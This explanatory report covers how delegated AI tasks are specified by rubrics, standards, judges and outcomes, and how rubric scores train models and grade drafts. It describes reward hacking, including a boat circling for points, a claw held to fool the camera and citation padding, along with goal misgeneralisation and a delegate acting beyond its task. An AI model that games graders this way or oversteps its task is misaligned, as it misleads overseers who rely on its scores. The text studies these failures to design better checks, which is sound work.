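# Specifying delegated AI tasks by rubrics, outcomes and agreed standards

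## What does it mean to specify an AI task by reference to a rubric or standard?

*Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a 2021 brief by Tim Rudner and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines specification in machine learning as conveying to a system what its designers would like it to do. Some tasks are easy to specify. A designer can state quite exactly which tiles of an online picture puzzle contain a traffic light. Few people could state as exactly what makes a report useful or a legal memo sound, and AI systems now do a good deal of such work. Requesters who cannot fit what they want into the request often point to something outside it, such as a list of criteria, a published standard, or an outcome that must occur. Teachers and the parties to contracts have long done the same. The practice is more complicated with AI systems because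 the list or standard may also be used to train the system that does the work.

Suppose a town councillor asks an AI system for a four-page brief, with citations, on whether to replace the town's diesel buses with electric ones. She could describe a procedure, such as searching two particular databases, reading everything since 2023 on operating costs, summarising it, and putting the recommendation last. She could name a result, such as the council's fact-checker finding no errors. Or she could point to a document or a judge, by asking that the brief meet the twelve points on an attached sheet or satisfy the head of transport. A system can follow every step of a procedure and still produce a useless brief. Naming a result leaves the method open, but somebody has to establish whether the result occurred. Pointing to a document or a judge places the definition of good work outside the request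 itself.

The brief is a delegated task, meaning work that a person or organisation (the requester) hands to an AI system, which chooses how to do it. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), distinguishes delegation from cutting a job into pieces. Delegation also assigns authority and responsibility, so somebody has to answer for the outcome. "Specification" can mean either the act of specifying a task or the result. The result is whatever determines what counts as doing the task well. In the councillor's case, that includes her own sentence, the attached sheet and any test the brief must pass.

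### Rubrics, criteria and graders

A rubric is a finite list of criteria, usually weighted, for grading a piece of work. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement. They require a rubric for AI output to state its criteria in words, organise them, divide them into independent units, and let different evaluators reach the same result. A teacher who gives a whole essay one mark is using what they call a holistic rubric, which they treat as a forerunner of true rubrics. An analytic rubric gives separate marks for, say, sourcing and reasoning. An atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no question.

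A set of rubrics for exactly the councillor's kind of request already exists. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, collected 101 research requests and had people write between 20 and 43 criteria for each, 2,593 in all. Each criterion carries a weight from −5 to +5. Weights of 4 or 5 in either direction mark what a minimally acceptable answer must contain or must not do, and smaller weights mark what is merely desirable or regrettable. A grader decides whether the answer satisfies each criterion fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0), and the score is

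$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $m_i$ the grader's verdict on it. The denominator is the highest total that an answer could reach.

Suppose the rubric for the bus brief has four criteria: it compares lifetime costs (+5), it gives a source for every figure (+4), it covers the cost of charging equipment at the depot (+3), and it states a figure that the cited source does not contain (−4). A brief that compares the costs, sources about half its figures, omits the charging equipment and misquotes one source scores (5 + 2 + 0 − 4) / 12, or 0.25. Without the misquotation it would score 0.58. The weights therefore add a judgement about how much one fault matters relative to another. Many rubrics are simpler. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the general form as a set of yes-or-no verdicts with non-negative weights that add up to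 one.

The grader is the person, program or AI model that decides whether the work meets each criterion. Papers also call it a "verifier" or "judge". *RubricHub* (2026) divides criteria by the kind of grader they need. A short program can count words or check a format, while criteria about reasoning depth and tone need a language model. *RubricHub* uses "verifiable" only for what a program can check. Tomašev and colleagues use it more broadly, for how difficult and expensive it is to validate an outcome. In this broader sense, a claim is verifiable if a third party can establish it at an acceptable cost, even if a program can't check it. Companies have begun to build rubrics and graders into products, as in Anthropic's Outcomes feature.

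### How a score comes to shape behaviour

A learned system composes a brief using a very large set of adjustable numbers, rather than following rules that a programmer wrote, as an ordinary program does. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs improve by some measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes modern deep learning as using large amounts of computation to learn complex relationships from very large datasets. In reinforcement learning, one kind of training, the model produces an attempt, a grader scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make higher-scoring kinds of attempts more probable. The cycle then repeats, over billions of steps for some difficult games.

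Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the rubric score of response $y$ to request $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model. The KL term measures how far the model in training diverges from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. Training therefore favors any change that raises the average score without moving the model too far from the reference. The penalty discourages large changes, but it doesn't correct a score that rewards the wrong thing.

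A rubric applied only after the work is finished has no influence on that work and only measures it. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes tests in which the research system received only the original request, and the testers kept the rubrics back for scoring. Once the same rubric supplies the reward in training, its omissions and the weight it gives each criterion influence the next brief the system produces.

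The score is then a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for what the requester wants. Reward hacking means raising the proxy while moving away from what it was meant to measure. In the standard example, retold in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), researchers trained a system on the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the game's points as reward. The system drove in small circles, collecting bonus items and hitting other boats, and outscored every human player without ever racing. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish two problems that this example combines: reward misspecification, in which designers supply an imperfect objective, and reward hacking, in which the system exploits the loophole.

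Written work has similar loopholes, although they are harder to see than a boat going round in circles. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that feedback during training may reward the appearance of correctness when the requester needed the task done. For example, a grader who counts citations will mark a brief with forty of them as well sourced, even if they don't support its claims.

### The AI system as a delegate

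How much a specification has to spell out depends on how the system interprets it. In their 2022 handbook chapter *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Tallinn and Ngo describe an approach called supervised delegation, which they place between the more familiar pictures of AI as a tool and as a fully autonomous agent. A tool, such as a search engine, offers a predefined set of functions through an interface, and the user picks among them. A fully autonomous agent acquires goals during training and pursues them over long periods, possibly with no human able to veto its actions. A delegate decides for itself how to carry out a request, as an autonomous agent would, but it has no persistent goals beyond what somebody has asked of it.

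Tallinn and Ngo define a delegate as aligned with a person if it tries to do only what that person intends, within the tasks that the person has delegated. The word "only" has some odd consequences. If the system finishes the bus brief and then writes to a manufacturer for a quotation, it has gone wrong by this definition, even if it correctly guessed that the councillor would be glad of one. An aligned delegate also wouldn't step in to stop her from making a run of bad choices. Tallinn and Ngo accept both results in exchange for a clear boundary, and they suggest that evaluators penalise even useful acts outside the task. An evaluator can tell whether an act was part of the job much more easily than they can work out its long-term consequences.

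They are also wary of the more ambitious aim of building systems that serve a person's ideal preferences. Such a system might conclude that it understands the person's interests better than the person does, and then hide information or disobey.

The scope of a task depends on context as well as the words of the request. Tallinn and Ngo draw on pragmatics, the study of what speakers mean in context, and expect a delegate to grasp what a request implies. For example, nobody who asks for a cited brief needs to add that the cited papers should exist. Sharma and colleagues grade this ability directly, with a category for points that a well-informed reader would expect without asking, such as the side effects in an explanation of a medical treatment. On any sensible reading, that task includes covering side effects but not writing to the manufacturer. The scope is less clear when a brief compares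 two kinds of bus and then advises the council to postpone buying either. For such cases, the chapter offers no test beyond reading the request as a competent person would.

That is one reason for the word "supervised". Tallinn and Ngo describe a design goal without assuming that training will reach it, so they want people to keep evaluating these systems after release. They also point out that alignment is always alignment with somebody. The councillor gives the instructions, but the developer's terms of use limit what she can ask, and the law limits both.

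### Four things a specification can refer to

A rubric can be a fixed list, with all its wording settled before the work starts. *Dr. Bench* (2025) applies one list to every report, with two points for a clear three-part structure, one for smooth transitions, and an item on whether citations appear in the body of the text or only at the end. Sharma and colleagues had a new list written for each request. Shan and Shao place these two approaches at opposite ends of a scale, from general principles that apply before anyone has seen the request to criteria that depend on it. Even with fixed wording, two careful readers could disagree on some items, such as the *Dr. Bench* item on whether a report shows deep understanding of complex issues.

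A requester can specify a task by reference to a published standard. Chen and colleagues, for example, describe rubrics whose criteria come from legal statutes or financial guidelines. A standard usually holds far more detail than a requester could write, and other people have already debated it, but they can also change it. If the councillor asks for a brief that follows the national guidance on public transport appraisal, and the ministry revises the guidance a week before delivery, her request does not make clear which edition she meant. A system that learned the old edition in training may keep following it whichever one she meant.

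A requester can *name a judge*, which settles who decides but leaves open what they will decide. The judge can be the head of transport or an AI model. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) uses a scoring method called RACE, in which a language model receives a research task, sets weights for broad dimensions such as comprehensiveness, writes its own detailed criteria under each, and then scores the report relative to a reference report. A requester who adopts RACE chooses how the rubric will be made without seeing the rubric. Matters of taste may require a judge. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a compelling logo, for which they expect a person will have to supply the standard through rounds of feedback.

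Success might be defined by *a future event*, such as the council adopting the recommendation or the new buses costing less to run after three years. An event can be much easier to observe than quality, but it also depends on things outside the system's control, such as an election or the price of electricity. Under what Tomašev and colleagues call contract-first decomposition, a requester delegates a piece of work only if somebody can verify its outcome precisely. Work that is too subjective, costly or complex to verify is divided further until each piece can be verified by an available check, such as a unit test (a small program that tests another program). They give open-ended research as an example of work that is hard to verify, so the bus brief is a difficult case.

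In practice, these kinds of reference are often combined. In RACE, a judge writes a list of criteria. A rubric drawn from a statute also turns a standard into a list, and that list stays the same when the statute changes.

### Whether the specification is right, and whether the system follows it

When a brief comes back wrong, the specification may not have matched what the councillor wanted, or the specification may have been sound and the system did something else. According to Analytics India Magazine, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind distinguished three kinds of specification in 2018: the ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is the blueprint the builders actually use, and the revealed specification is the behaviour that results. The first failure is a gap between the ideal and design specifications, and the second is a gap between the design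 and revealed specifications.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls checking the blueprint against the wishes validation: "did I build the right system?" *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) isolates this problem by assuming a training process that optimises its objective perfectly, with no limit on computation. Even then, the objective is only a proxy for the developer's goal, and an error remains wherever the two differ. The boat race is an example, since the system did just what the points rewarded.

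A difference between the stated criterion and the intended requirements is not necessarily a defect, though. Under the stricter test proposed in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), it is a defect only if optimising the criterion can select behaviour that violates the requirements. The councillor may have a favourite typeface that her rubric doesn't mention, but pursuing a high score doesn't push the system towards an unreadable one. A rubric that counts citations without checking them is defective, because padding raises the score. Economists call an agreement that leaves some situations open an incomplete contract, and by this test many incomplete specifications are harmless.

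An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts the standard example, in which researchers trained an agent in a video game and rewarded it if and only if it collected a coin. The agent learned to go to the end of the level, which closely coincided with collecting the coin during training but not afterwards.

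Papers classify underspecification differently. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reserves "specification gaming" for incorrect specifications. Specifications that leave several goals compatible with the training data are underspecified, and the paper puts these under goal misgeneralisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* instead lists underspecification as a common cause of goal misspecification.

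The grader adds a further ambiguity, because a criterion as graded can differ from the criterion as written, and only the graded one affects what a system learns in training. Tallinn and Ngo recall an experiment in which a person rewarded a system for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. The system learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it seemed to have grasped the ball. It disobeyed the words "grasp the ball", which were a good specification, but it did what the training signal rewarded, which was to win the approval of a person watching through a camera.

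These distinctions matter because each failure needs a different fix. The boat's points were at fault, so more practice on the same game would not have made it race. The coin-collecting agent needed levels with the coin in other places, and rewriting its reward would not have helped. Tallinn and Ngo recommend this remedy in general, varying the training situations until the intended goal and its substitutes stop coinciding. For the claw, the fix would have been to change what the grader could see.

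## How does a rubric direct what an AI system does?

A rubric can direct an AI system's work, as well as measure it, only if the system receives the grader's verdicts. During a task, a grader can check a draft and return the failures for another attempt, which changes only that piece of work. The rubric score can also serve as the reward in training, before anyone requests a task. This changes everything the model does afterwards, including its work for people who have never seen the rubric.

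### Grading a draft and sending it back

Anthropic opened a feature of this kind, Outcomes, to developers in May 2026. It is part of Managed Agents, a service for running Claude models as agents, which work through many steps using tools such as web search. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the requester supplies a description of the thing to be made and a written rubric, which is required. The sample rubric, for a spreadsheet that values a company, requires revenue figures from the last five fiscal years and a long-run growth rate no higher than that of GDP. Anthropic advises against criteria like "the data looks good", because the grader scores each criterion separately and vague ones produce noisy verdicts.

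The agent writes a draft, and the platform then starts a grader with its own context window (the text a model can use when it responds). The grader sees the rubric and the draft but not the reasoning behind it. It explains which criteria passed and which failed, the agent revises the draft, and the grader checks it again. The requester can set the maximum number of rounds, which is three by default and can be no higher than twenty. The loop stops when the draft passes or the rounds run out. If the rounds run out, the requester is left with a draft that the grader never passed. The loop also stops if somebody interrupts it or if the rubric doesn't fit the work, for instance because it contradicts the task description.

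In *Outcomes*, a guide on Anthropic's site, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) follow one run of a job much like the councillor's. They requested a one-page cited brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars in the United States, covering seven topics. The rubric was stricter than the request. The request only named "demand charges" (fees based on a station's peak power draw), but the rubric required a figure for them in dollars per kilowatt or as a share of operating costs. The request also included the economics of a named operator, for which the rubric required a net profit or loss, cited to the company's own annual or quarterly report filed with the US securities regulator. The grader also had to open every cited page, search it for the quoted words and judge whether they supported the claim.

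The first draft covered five of the seven topics. It discussed demand charges without a number and cited a news article for the losses of EVgo, a charging company. The second draft added the number and cited a press release that EVgo had filed on the regulator's site, but the grader rejected that source. The third draft cited the accounts and passed, about thirteen minutes after the start. Nowicki and Bhat point out that the request as worded would have allowed both earlier faults. The drafts improved because the rubric's author had decided beforehand what would count as enough.

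They also warn that a grader approves everything by default. If it is told to check that a brief covers demand charges, it can find a paragraph on the subject and pass the brief without opening a source, so the criterion has to require evidence. An overly strict grader causes an extra round, but a lenient one ends the loop before the faulty draft is fixed.

Nowicki and Bhat think that giving the writer the rubric and asking it to check itself helps it work toward the criteria but doesn't replace a separate grader, since a writer will report a pass whenever it judges that it has passed and won't reopen a page it has already cited. The grader is only partly independent, however, because it is the same model with the same tools. An error that comes from the model itself rather than from the session could get past both.

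Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that Outcomes raised the success rate by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. In internal tests of file generation, success rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for slides. These are Anthropic's own figures for its own product, and "up to 10 points" describes the best case. The announcement omits the number of tasks and how Anthropic judged success.

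Other developers have built similar loops. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, released a component for this in June 2026. *Introducing Rubrics* (Seshadri and Runkle, 2026) likens it to /goal, a command that lets users of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex set a condition. LangChain's grader can run its own tools and, unlike Anthropic's grader, can read the full transcript of the agent's work. In the paper's example, the agent wrote a function to find duplicates in a list, and the grader ran the test suite. One test failed because the function crashed when the list contained other lists. The second version passed. *Introducing Rubrics* recommends the component mainly for tasks with clear, checkable criteria, whereas Anthropic also offers Outcomes for tasks with subjective criteria, such as whether a text matches a brand's voice.

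### From verdicts to a reward

In these loops the agent learns in words what it got wrong, and its adjustable numbers stay as they were. Training works on those numbers, and for that the verdicts have to become a single score. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i\, g_i \;+\; \sum_{w_i<0} |w_i|\,(1-g_i)}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

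Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $g_i$ is 1 if the grader judges that the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. A response earns $w_i$ points for meeting a criterion with a positive weight. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and the response earns $|w_i|$ points for avoiding it. The score is the total points earned divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights.

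For example, a rubric might have three criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2, and a fault weighted −4, so the absolute values of the weights add up to 14. A response that meets the first and third criteria but commits the fault earns 5 + 2 = 7 points and scores 7/14, or 0.50. Without the fault, the same response earns 4 more points and scores 11/14, or 0.79.

*ResearchRubrics* instead subtracts the fault's weight and divides by the total of the positive weights alone, which would give these two responses 0.30 and 0.70. An empty page scores 0 under this formula but 4/14, or 0.29, under that of Mahmoud and colleagues, which gives credit for the fault's absence. A requester who sets a pass mark therefore has to know which formula is in use. The choice makes no difference in the usual kind of training, which compares only responses to the same request, because under any one rubric each score is the other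 rescaled and shifted.

The method for that comparison is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier methods trained a second model, the critic, to estimate how good a response one could expect. GRPO takes the average of a group of responses as its yardstick, which saves a good deal of computation. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) describes such group-based methods as the dominant approach where programs can check the answers, and most of the rubric experiments below use GRPO too. The model writes several responses to one prompt, the grader scores each, and the training procedure computes for each response an advantage

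$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the response's score and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group. In practice, as in *MDP-GRPO* (2026), a tiny constant added to $\sigma$ prevents division by zero.

Suppose four responses score 1.00, 0.79, 0.50 and 0.21 on the rubric above. Their mean is 0.625 and their standard deviation about 0.30, so their advantages are roughly +1.3, +0.6, −0.4 and −1.4. Training then makes responses like the first two more probable and responses like the last two less probable, in proportion to their advantages and within limits on the size of each step. The response that scored 0.50 becomes less probable here, but in a weaker group it would have become more probable. If all four had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. A rubric that every response passes, or every response fails,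 is therefore useless for training even if each criterion is sensible.

The single score also does not show which criteria a response met. With the weights above, a response that meets only the first criterion and one that meets only the second and third both score 9/14, provided that neither commits the fault. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) objects to this loss of information, and adds that fixed points reflect how much a criterion should count but not how well it separates the responses being scored. The paper borrows a model from educational testing that estimates how difficult each exam question is and how sharply it distinguishes strong candidates from weak ones. It uses the pattern of verdicts across the criteria as evidence of a response's underlying quality.

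A weighted sum also lets strengths offset faults, which a requester may not want. If the −4 in the example stands for an invented source, a response that meets every positive criterion but invents a source still scores 10/14, or 0.71. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, allow a veto, by which failure on a critical criterion cancels the reward from all the others. They also let the reward for any one quality level off beyond a threshold, so that a model can't keep adding polish to make up for weak reasoning.

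### Does training on criteria work better than training on one overall mark?

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared rubrics with the obvious alternative, asking an AI grader to rate a response from 1 to 10. It used about 20,000 prompts in medicine and another 20,000 or so in science. For each prompt, a language model used a reference answer to write a rubric, with 7.5 items on average, and marked each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula yields 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first because overcorrection is dangerous. The rubric gives 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending the smaller dose and 4 for explaining why a partial correction comes first.

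The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using GRPO with 16 responses per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the grader marks each criterion yes or no, and a formula adds up the weights of the criteria met. In implicit aggregation, the grader sees the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. The baselines were an overall rating without a rubric, an overall rating by a grader that could see the reference answer, and a fixed list of four generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, used for every prompt.

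Implicit aggregation did best, beating the plain rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. The generic list did worse than the rubrics written for each prompt because, according to Gunjal and colleagues, it missed what each prompt required.

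The figure of 31% flatters the rubrics somewhat, because they drew on reference answers that the plain grader never saw. Against the grader that did see the reference answer, the advantage was small. A follow-up experiment, which trained on HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, helps to separate the two influences:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating, no reference answer | 23.9% |
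| Overall rating, reference answer in view | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written with reference answers | 35.9% |

The first and third rows are the cleaner comparison because neither reward used a reference answer, and there the rubric raised the score by about 8 points. It doesn't seem to matter much that a stronger model wrote the criteria, since rubrics written by GPT-4o-mini, also without reference answers, led to a score of 32.7% in a similar run.

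A grader that read the criteria and then formed its own overall view gave a better training signal than the weighted formula did, which suggests that the formula is not central to the method. Removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. In this experiment, a broad list of things to look for helped, but the weights on them mattered little. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls had no effect because a language model is poor at foreseeing the mistakes that another model will make.

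The most plausible reason criteria help is that a grader asked for a single mark has to decide what matters as well as how good the response is, and may decide what matters carelessly. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a request to translate a short greeting into Spanish. Their AI grader gave 100 out of 100 both to a correct translation and to a jumble of several languages. When the same model graded both responses against a checklist that covered whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate, it gave the correct translation 95 and the jumble 0.

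Rubrics may help weak graders most. When Gunjal and colleagues used a grader with only 7 billion parameters, a rubric raised the trained model's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the score rose from 25.3% to 27.9%.

Scoring by criteria also allows partial credit. A test of the final answer alone gives zero to both a nearly complete solution and nonsense, and full marks to a right answer reached by bad reasoning. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues argue for partial credit. Chen and colleagues report that researchers have used rubrics to penalise spurious steps in mathematics, where programs could already check the answer.

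### Checklists, larger rubric sets and their side effects

Viswanathan and colleagues compared the same grader with and without criteria. They started with 130,000 instructions that real users had given to chatbots. For each instruction, several models wrote responses of varying quality, and a larger model listed the ways a response could fail and gave each one a weight. The grader then scored every response from 0 to 100 on each item in the list, averaged over 25 attempts because single scores fluctuate. When a program could check an item, such as whether a given word appears, the program's result counted too.

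They used direct preference optimization rather than GRPO. They took two responses to each instruction, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, and trained the model to prefer the response with the higher weighted average.

Training with the checklist improved the model on all five benchmarks. On FollowBench, which tests instructions with several constraints at once, the share of responses that met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. Training with the same grader but no checklist lowered it to 70.3%. The results also depended on the quality of the checklists. When a model wrote them by simply restating the instruction as a list, the trained model scored slightly below its starting point on IFEval, a benchmark of format constraints that programs can check.

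Reward models, which predict human preferences from many past comparisons, gave mixed results. One did better than the checklist on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, with a win rate of 44.8% against 36.2%, but it made the model worse on FollowBench. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping, though checklists were the more reliable choice for following detailed instructions. They also required a lot of computation, since grading the whole set took about four days on eight high-end processors.

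Huang and colleagues used more rubrics, collecting over 10,000 from people and language models. With only about 5,000 training examples, they raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks, mostly of writing, emotional understanding and instruction-following, from 65.3 to 70.5. That put it ahead of DeepSeek-V3, a model more than twenty times its size. They found that simply adding more rubrics improved results little. They also dropped prompts on which the model already scored very high or very low.

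They also found that training on strict constraints and open-ended creative work at the same time often made the model worse overall, which they call a seesaw effect. They therefore trained on the two in separate stages, but the score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, still fell from 83.6 to 81.7. An independent test of the same model in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) confirmed gains on open-ended writing and drops on IFEval and a second instruction-following test. The paper also reports gains on every benchmark it used when rubrics were combined with programs that check hard constraints.

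Developers of much larger systems also use rubrics. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes an open trillion-parameter model whose developers wrote rubrics for training it on subjective tasks.

### How researchers measure the gains

Most of the evidence that rubric training works comes from tests scored with rubrics or by AI graders. HealthBench scores answers against rubrics, so it tests the skill that rubric training teaches. In Gunjal and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4o-mini graded the model's answers in training and on HealthBench. The physicians' criteria in the test were new to the model, but any response style that GPT-4o-mini tended to score highly would have raised both the training and test scores.

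Some results come from measures even closer to the training signal. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a rise in reward of up to 160%, but that reward is the score from the rubric grader used in training. The paper supports this result with gains on two outside benchmarks, one of them a harder version of HealthBench. In *Autorubric* (2026), a small training run raised the average rubric score from 0.756 to 0.795 on 81 prompts, but the researchers had used the same prompts to choose which version of the model to keep. *RubricHub* bases its claim to a leading result on a HealthBench score of 69.3.

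Tests with fixed answers or program checks avoid this circularity, but the gains on them are smaller and less consistent. These gains include the improvement of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond. The checklist training of Viswanathan and colleagues raised the average IFEval score by 1.3 points, though they warn that small differences on that benchmark are probably noise. Huang and colleagues' model lost almost 2 points on IFEval but gained 4.1 on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, and 0.8 on the 2025 edition, although none of their rubrics was designed for mathematics.

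Bhattarai and colleagues offer perhaps the most encouraging case. They derived rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents that the grader, but not the model in training, could consult. The model earned 71.7% of the available reward on held-out rubrics and also improved on four math and science tests that were not based on those documents. Such tests show that rubric training can improve reasoning beyond the rubric. They can't show that a brief or a legal memo has improved, because such work has no answer key, which is why a rubric was used.

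## Do written criteria capture what the requester wants, and do graders agree on them?

A rubric can be faulty before anyone trains a system on it. It may omit something the requester cares about or require something good work doesn't need, and two competent graders may read the same criterion differently. Rereading the rubric seldom exposes these faults. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, shows why with an invented spreadsheet task.

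### The Total column

A user supplies a small sales workbook and asks for a Total column on the third-quarter sheet, with the other sheets left unchanged. A rubric with three criteria seems to cover the request: the sheet gains a column labelled Total, each total equals the sum of that row's monthly values, and no other sheet changes.

The first of three attempts puts a formula in every row, so the totals update when somebody corrects a monthly figure. The second enters the same numbers as fixed values. The third uses formulas but also restyles a header on another sheet. The rubric gives the first two the same score, although a later correction to the August figures would leave the second workbook with a wrong total. The third passes or fails depending on whether the grader counts the restyled header as a change to the sheet.

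Hasanbeig and colleagues distinguish four defects. A criterion is unfair if work that does what the requester meant still fails it. A rubric is incomplete if no criterion covers an important difference between attempts, as with the formulas and the pasted values. A criterion is non-discriminating if all attempts pass it or all fail it. A criterion is uncheckable if the grader can't tell from the evidence whether it was met, as with the restyled header.

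A criterion that gives every attempt the same score may still belong in the rubric. For example, every attempt at editing a spreadsheet might leave the other sheets unchanged, and the user would still want a grader to check that. Such a criterion is useless as a training signal, but it could matter most to the user when the work arrives.

All four definitions refer to attempts at the task, so finding the defects requires attempts to examine. In RubricCraft, AI systems try the task, and a grader records a verdict and its evidence for each criterion on each attempt. An analyst system then searches the resulting grid for defects, and another system rewrites the faulty criteria. The attempts should vary in quality, because uniformly strong attempts give the analyst almost as little to compare as uniformly weak ones.

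### What the test on 259 tasks found

Hasanbeig and colleagues tried this on SpreadsheetBench v2, a set of business spreadsheet tasks. A typical task has 142 cells to get right and more than 6,000 to leave alone. Three AI models each attempted 259 tasks. The benchmark's own program, which compares cells with a reference workbook for each task, stood in for expert judgement.

For comparison, a model wrote a second set of rubrics from the request and the original workbook. Its only guidance was an instruction to write a grading rubric. The same AI grader then applied both sets. In the table, an output is wrong if fewer than 80% of the target cells match the reference.

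| | RubricCraft | Rubric from the prompt alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that passed | 29.5% | 42.6% |
| Outputs the program accepted but the rubric failed | 0% | 2.6% |
| Pairs of unequal outputs tied or ranked the wrong way round | 34.1% | 53.9% |
| Required fixes that the rubric covered | 46% | 57% |
| Expected values that the rubric contradicted | 2.6% | 14.0% |

The rubrics written from the prompt alone were almost five times as long. They covered more of the required fixes but contradicted the reference far more often. RubricCraft's rubrics did better overall but still passed almost three in ten wrong workbooks.

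These figures, however, provide little evidence about the value of comparing attempts. The system that wrote RubricCraft's rubrics could see what the reference workbook had changed, unlike the system it competed with. RubricCraft's unrepaired first drafts also did about as well as its finished rubrics. In repeated grading of one model's work, the drafts passed 32.7% of the wrong outputs and the repaired versions passed 32.1%. Hasanbeig and colleagues therefore credit the gain to drafting the rubrics with the reference in view. A requester who has no reference, such as a councillor who wants a brief on electric buses, would not have this advantage.

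The evidence for comparing attempts comes from a smaller experiment, which repaired the first-draft rubrics using attempts from all three models. This changed 20 rubrics that had survived a check against a single attempt. AI reviewers audited 19 of the repairs and judged that 11 improved the rubric, 4 made it worse and 4 made no difference. They also concluded that the benchmark's reference answer was wrong in 11 of the 19 cases.

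The 19 cases behind that second figure were ones where attempts by different models had exposed a conflict. Faulty references are likely to turn up in such cases, so the figure doesn't mean that most of the benchmark's answers are wrong. The auditors were AI systems, and the repairs were judged on the same outputs that had prompted them. On these tasks, the repaired rubrics passed 61% of one model's supposedly wrong outputs, against 11% without the repairs. Some of that increase came from overruling bad references, and some came from accepting a mistake that all three models had made, because comparing attempts can't expose an error they share.

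### Tests that a program runs

Having a program check the work isn't enough to avoid these problems, as the benchmark's own program shows. In one task, a model had to audit a workbook about a leveraged buyout (the purchase of a company mostly with borrowed money). The errors to fix included typed-in values that should be formulas. The model replaced a typed-in rate of 0.053 with a link to the debt schedule, where 0.018 and 0.035 add up to the same rate. It got all 21 target cells right, but the program failed the workbook because 46 of the 4,436 other cells didn't match the reference. The first mismatch on the program's list was that link, which makes the check unfair under the taxonomy above.

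Software tests have the same weakness. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that uses tests to grade solutions to real programming problems. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of these problems and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them. The auditors had picked problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower, but the flawed problems they found still make up about 16% of the full set. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, are broken.

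Tests can also be too lenient. Hasanbeig and colleagues cite EvalPlus, which gave an existing programming benchmark 80 times as many tests. The extra tests caught wrong programs that the original tests had passed, and changed the ranking of the models. Tests do at least give the same result on the same work every time, which human and AI graders don't.

### How often graders agree

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, had 182 professionals write 1,100 finance and law tasks with 19,356 criteria. For 101 of the tasks, two experts and several AI graders separately marked whether two models' answers met each criterion. The paper reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

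$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

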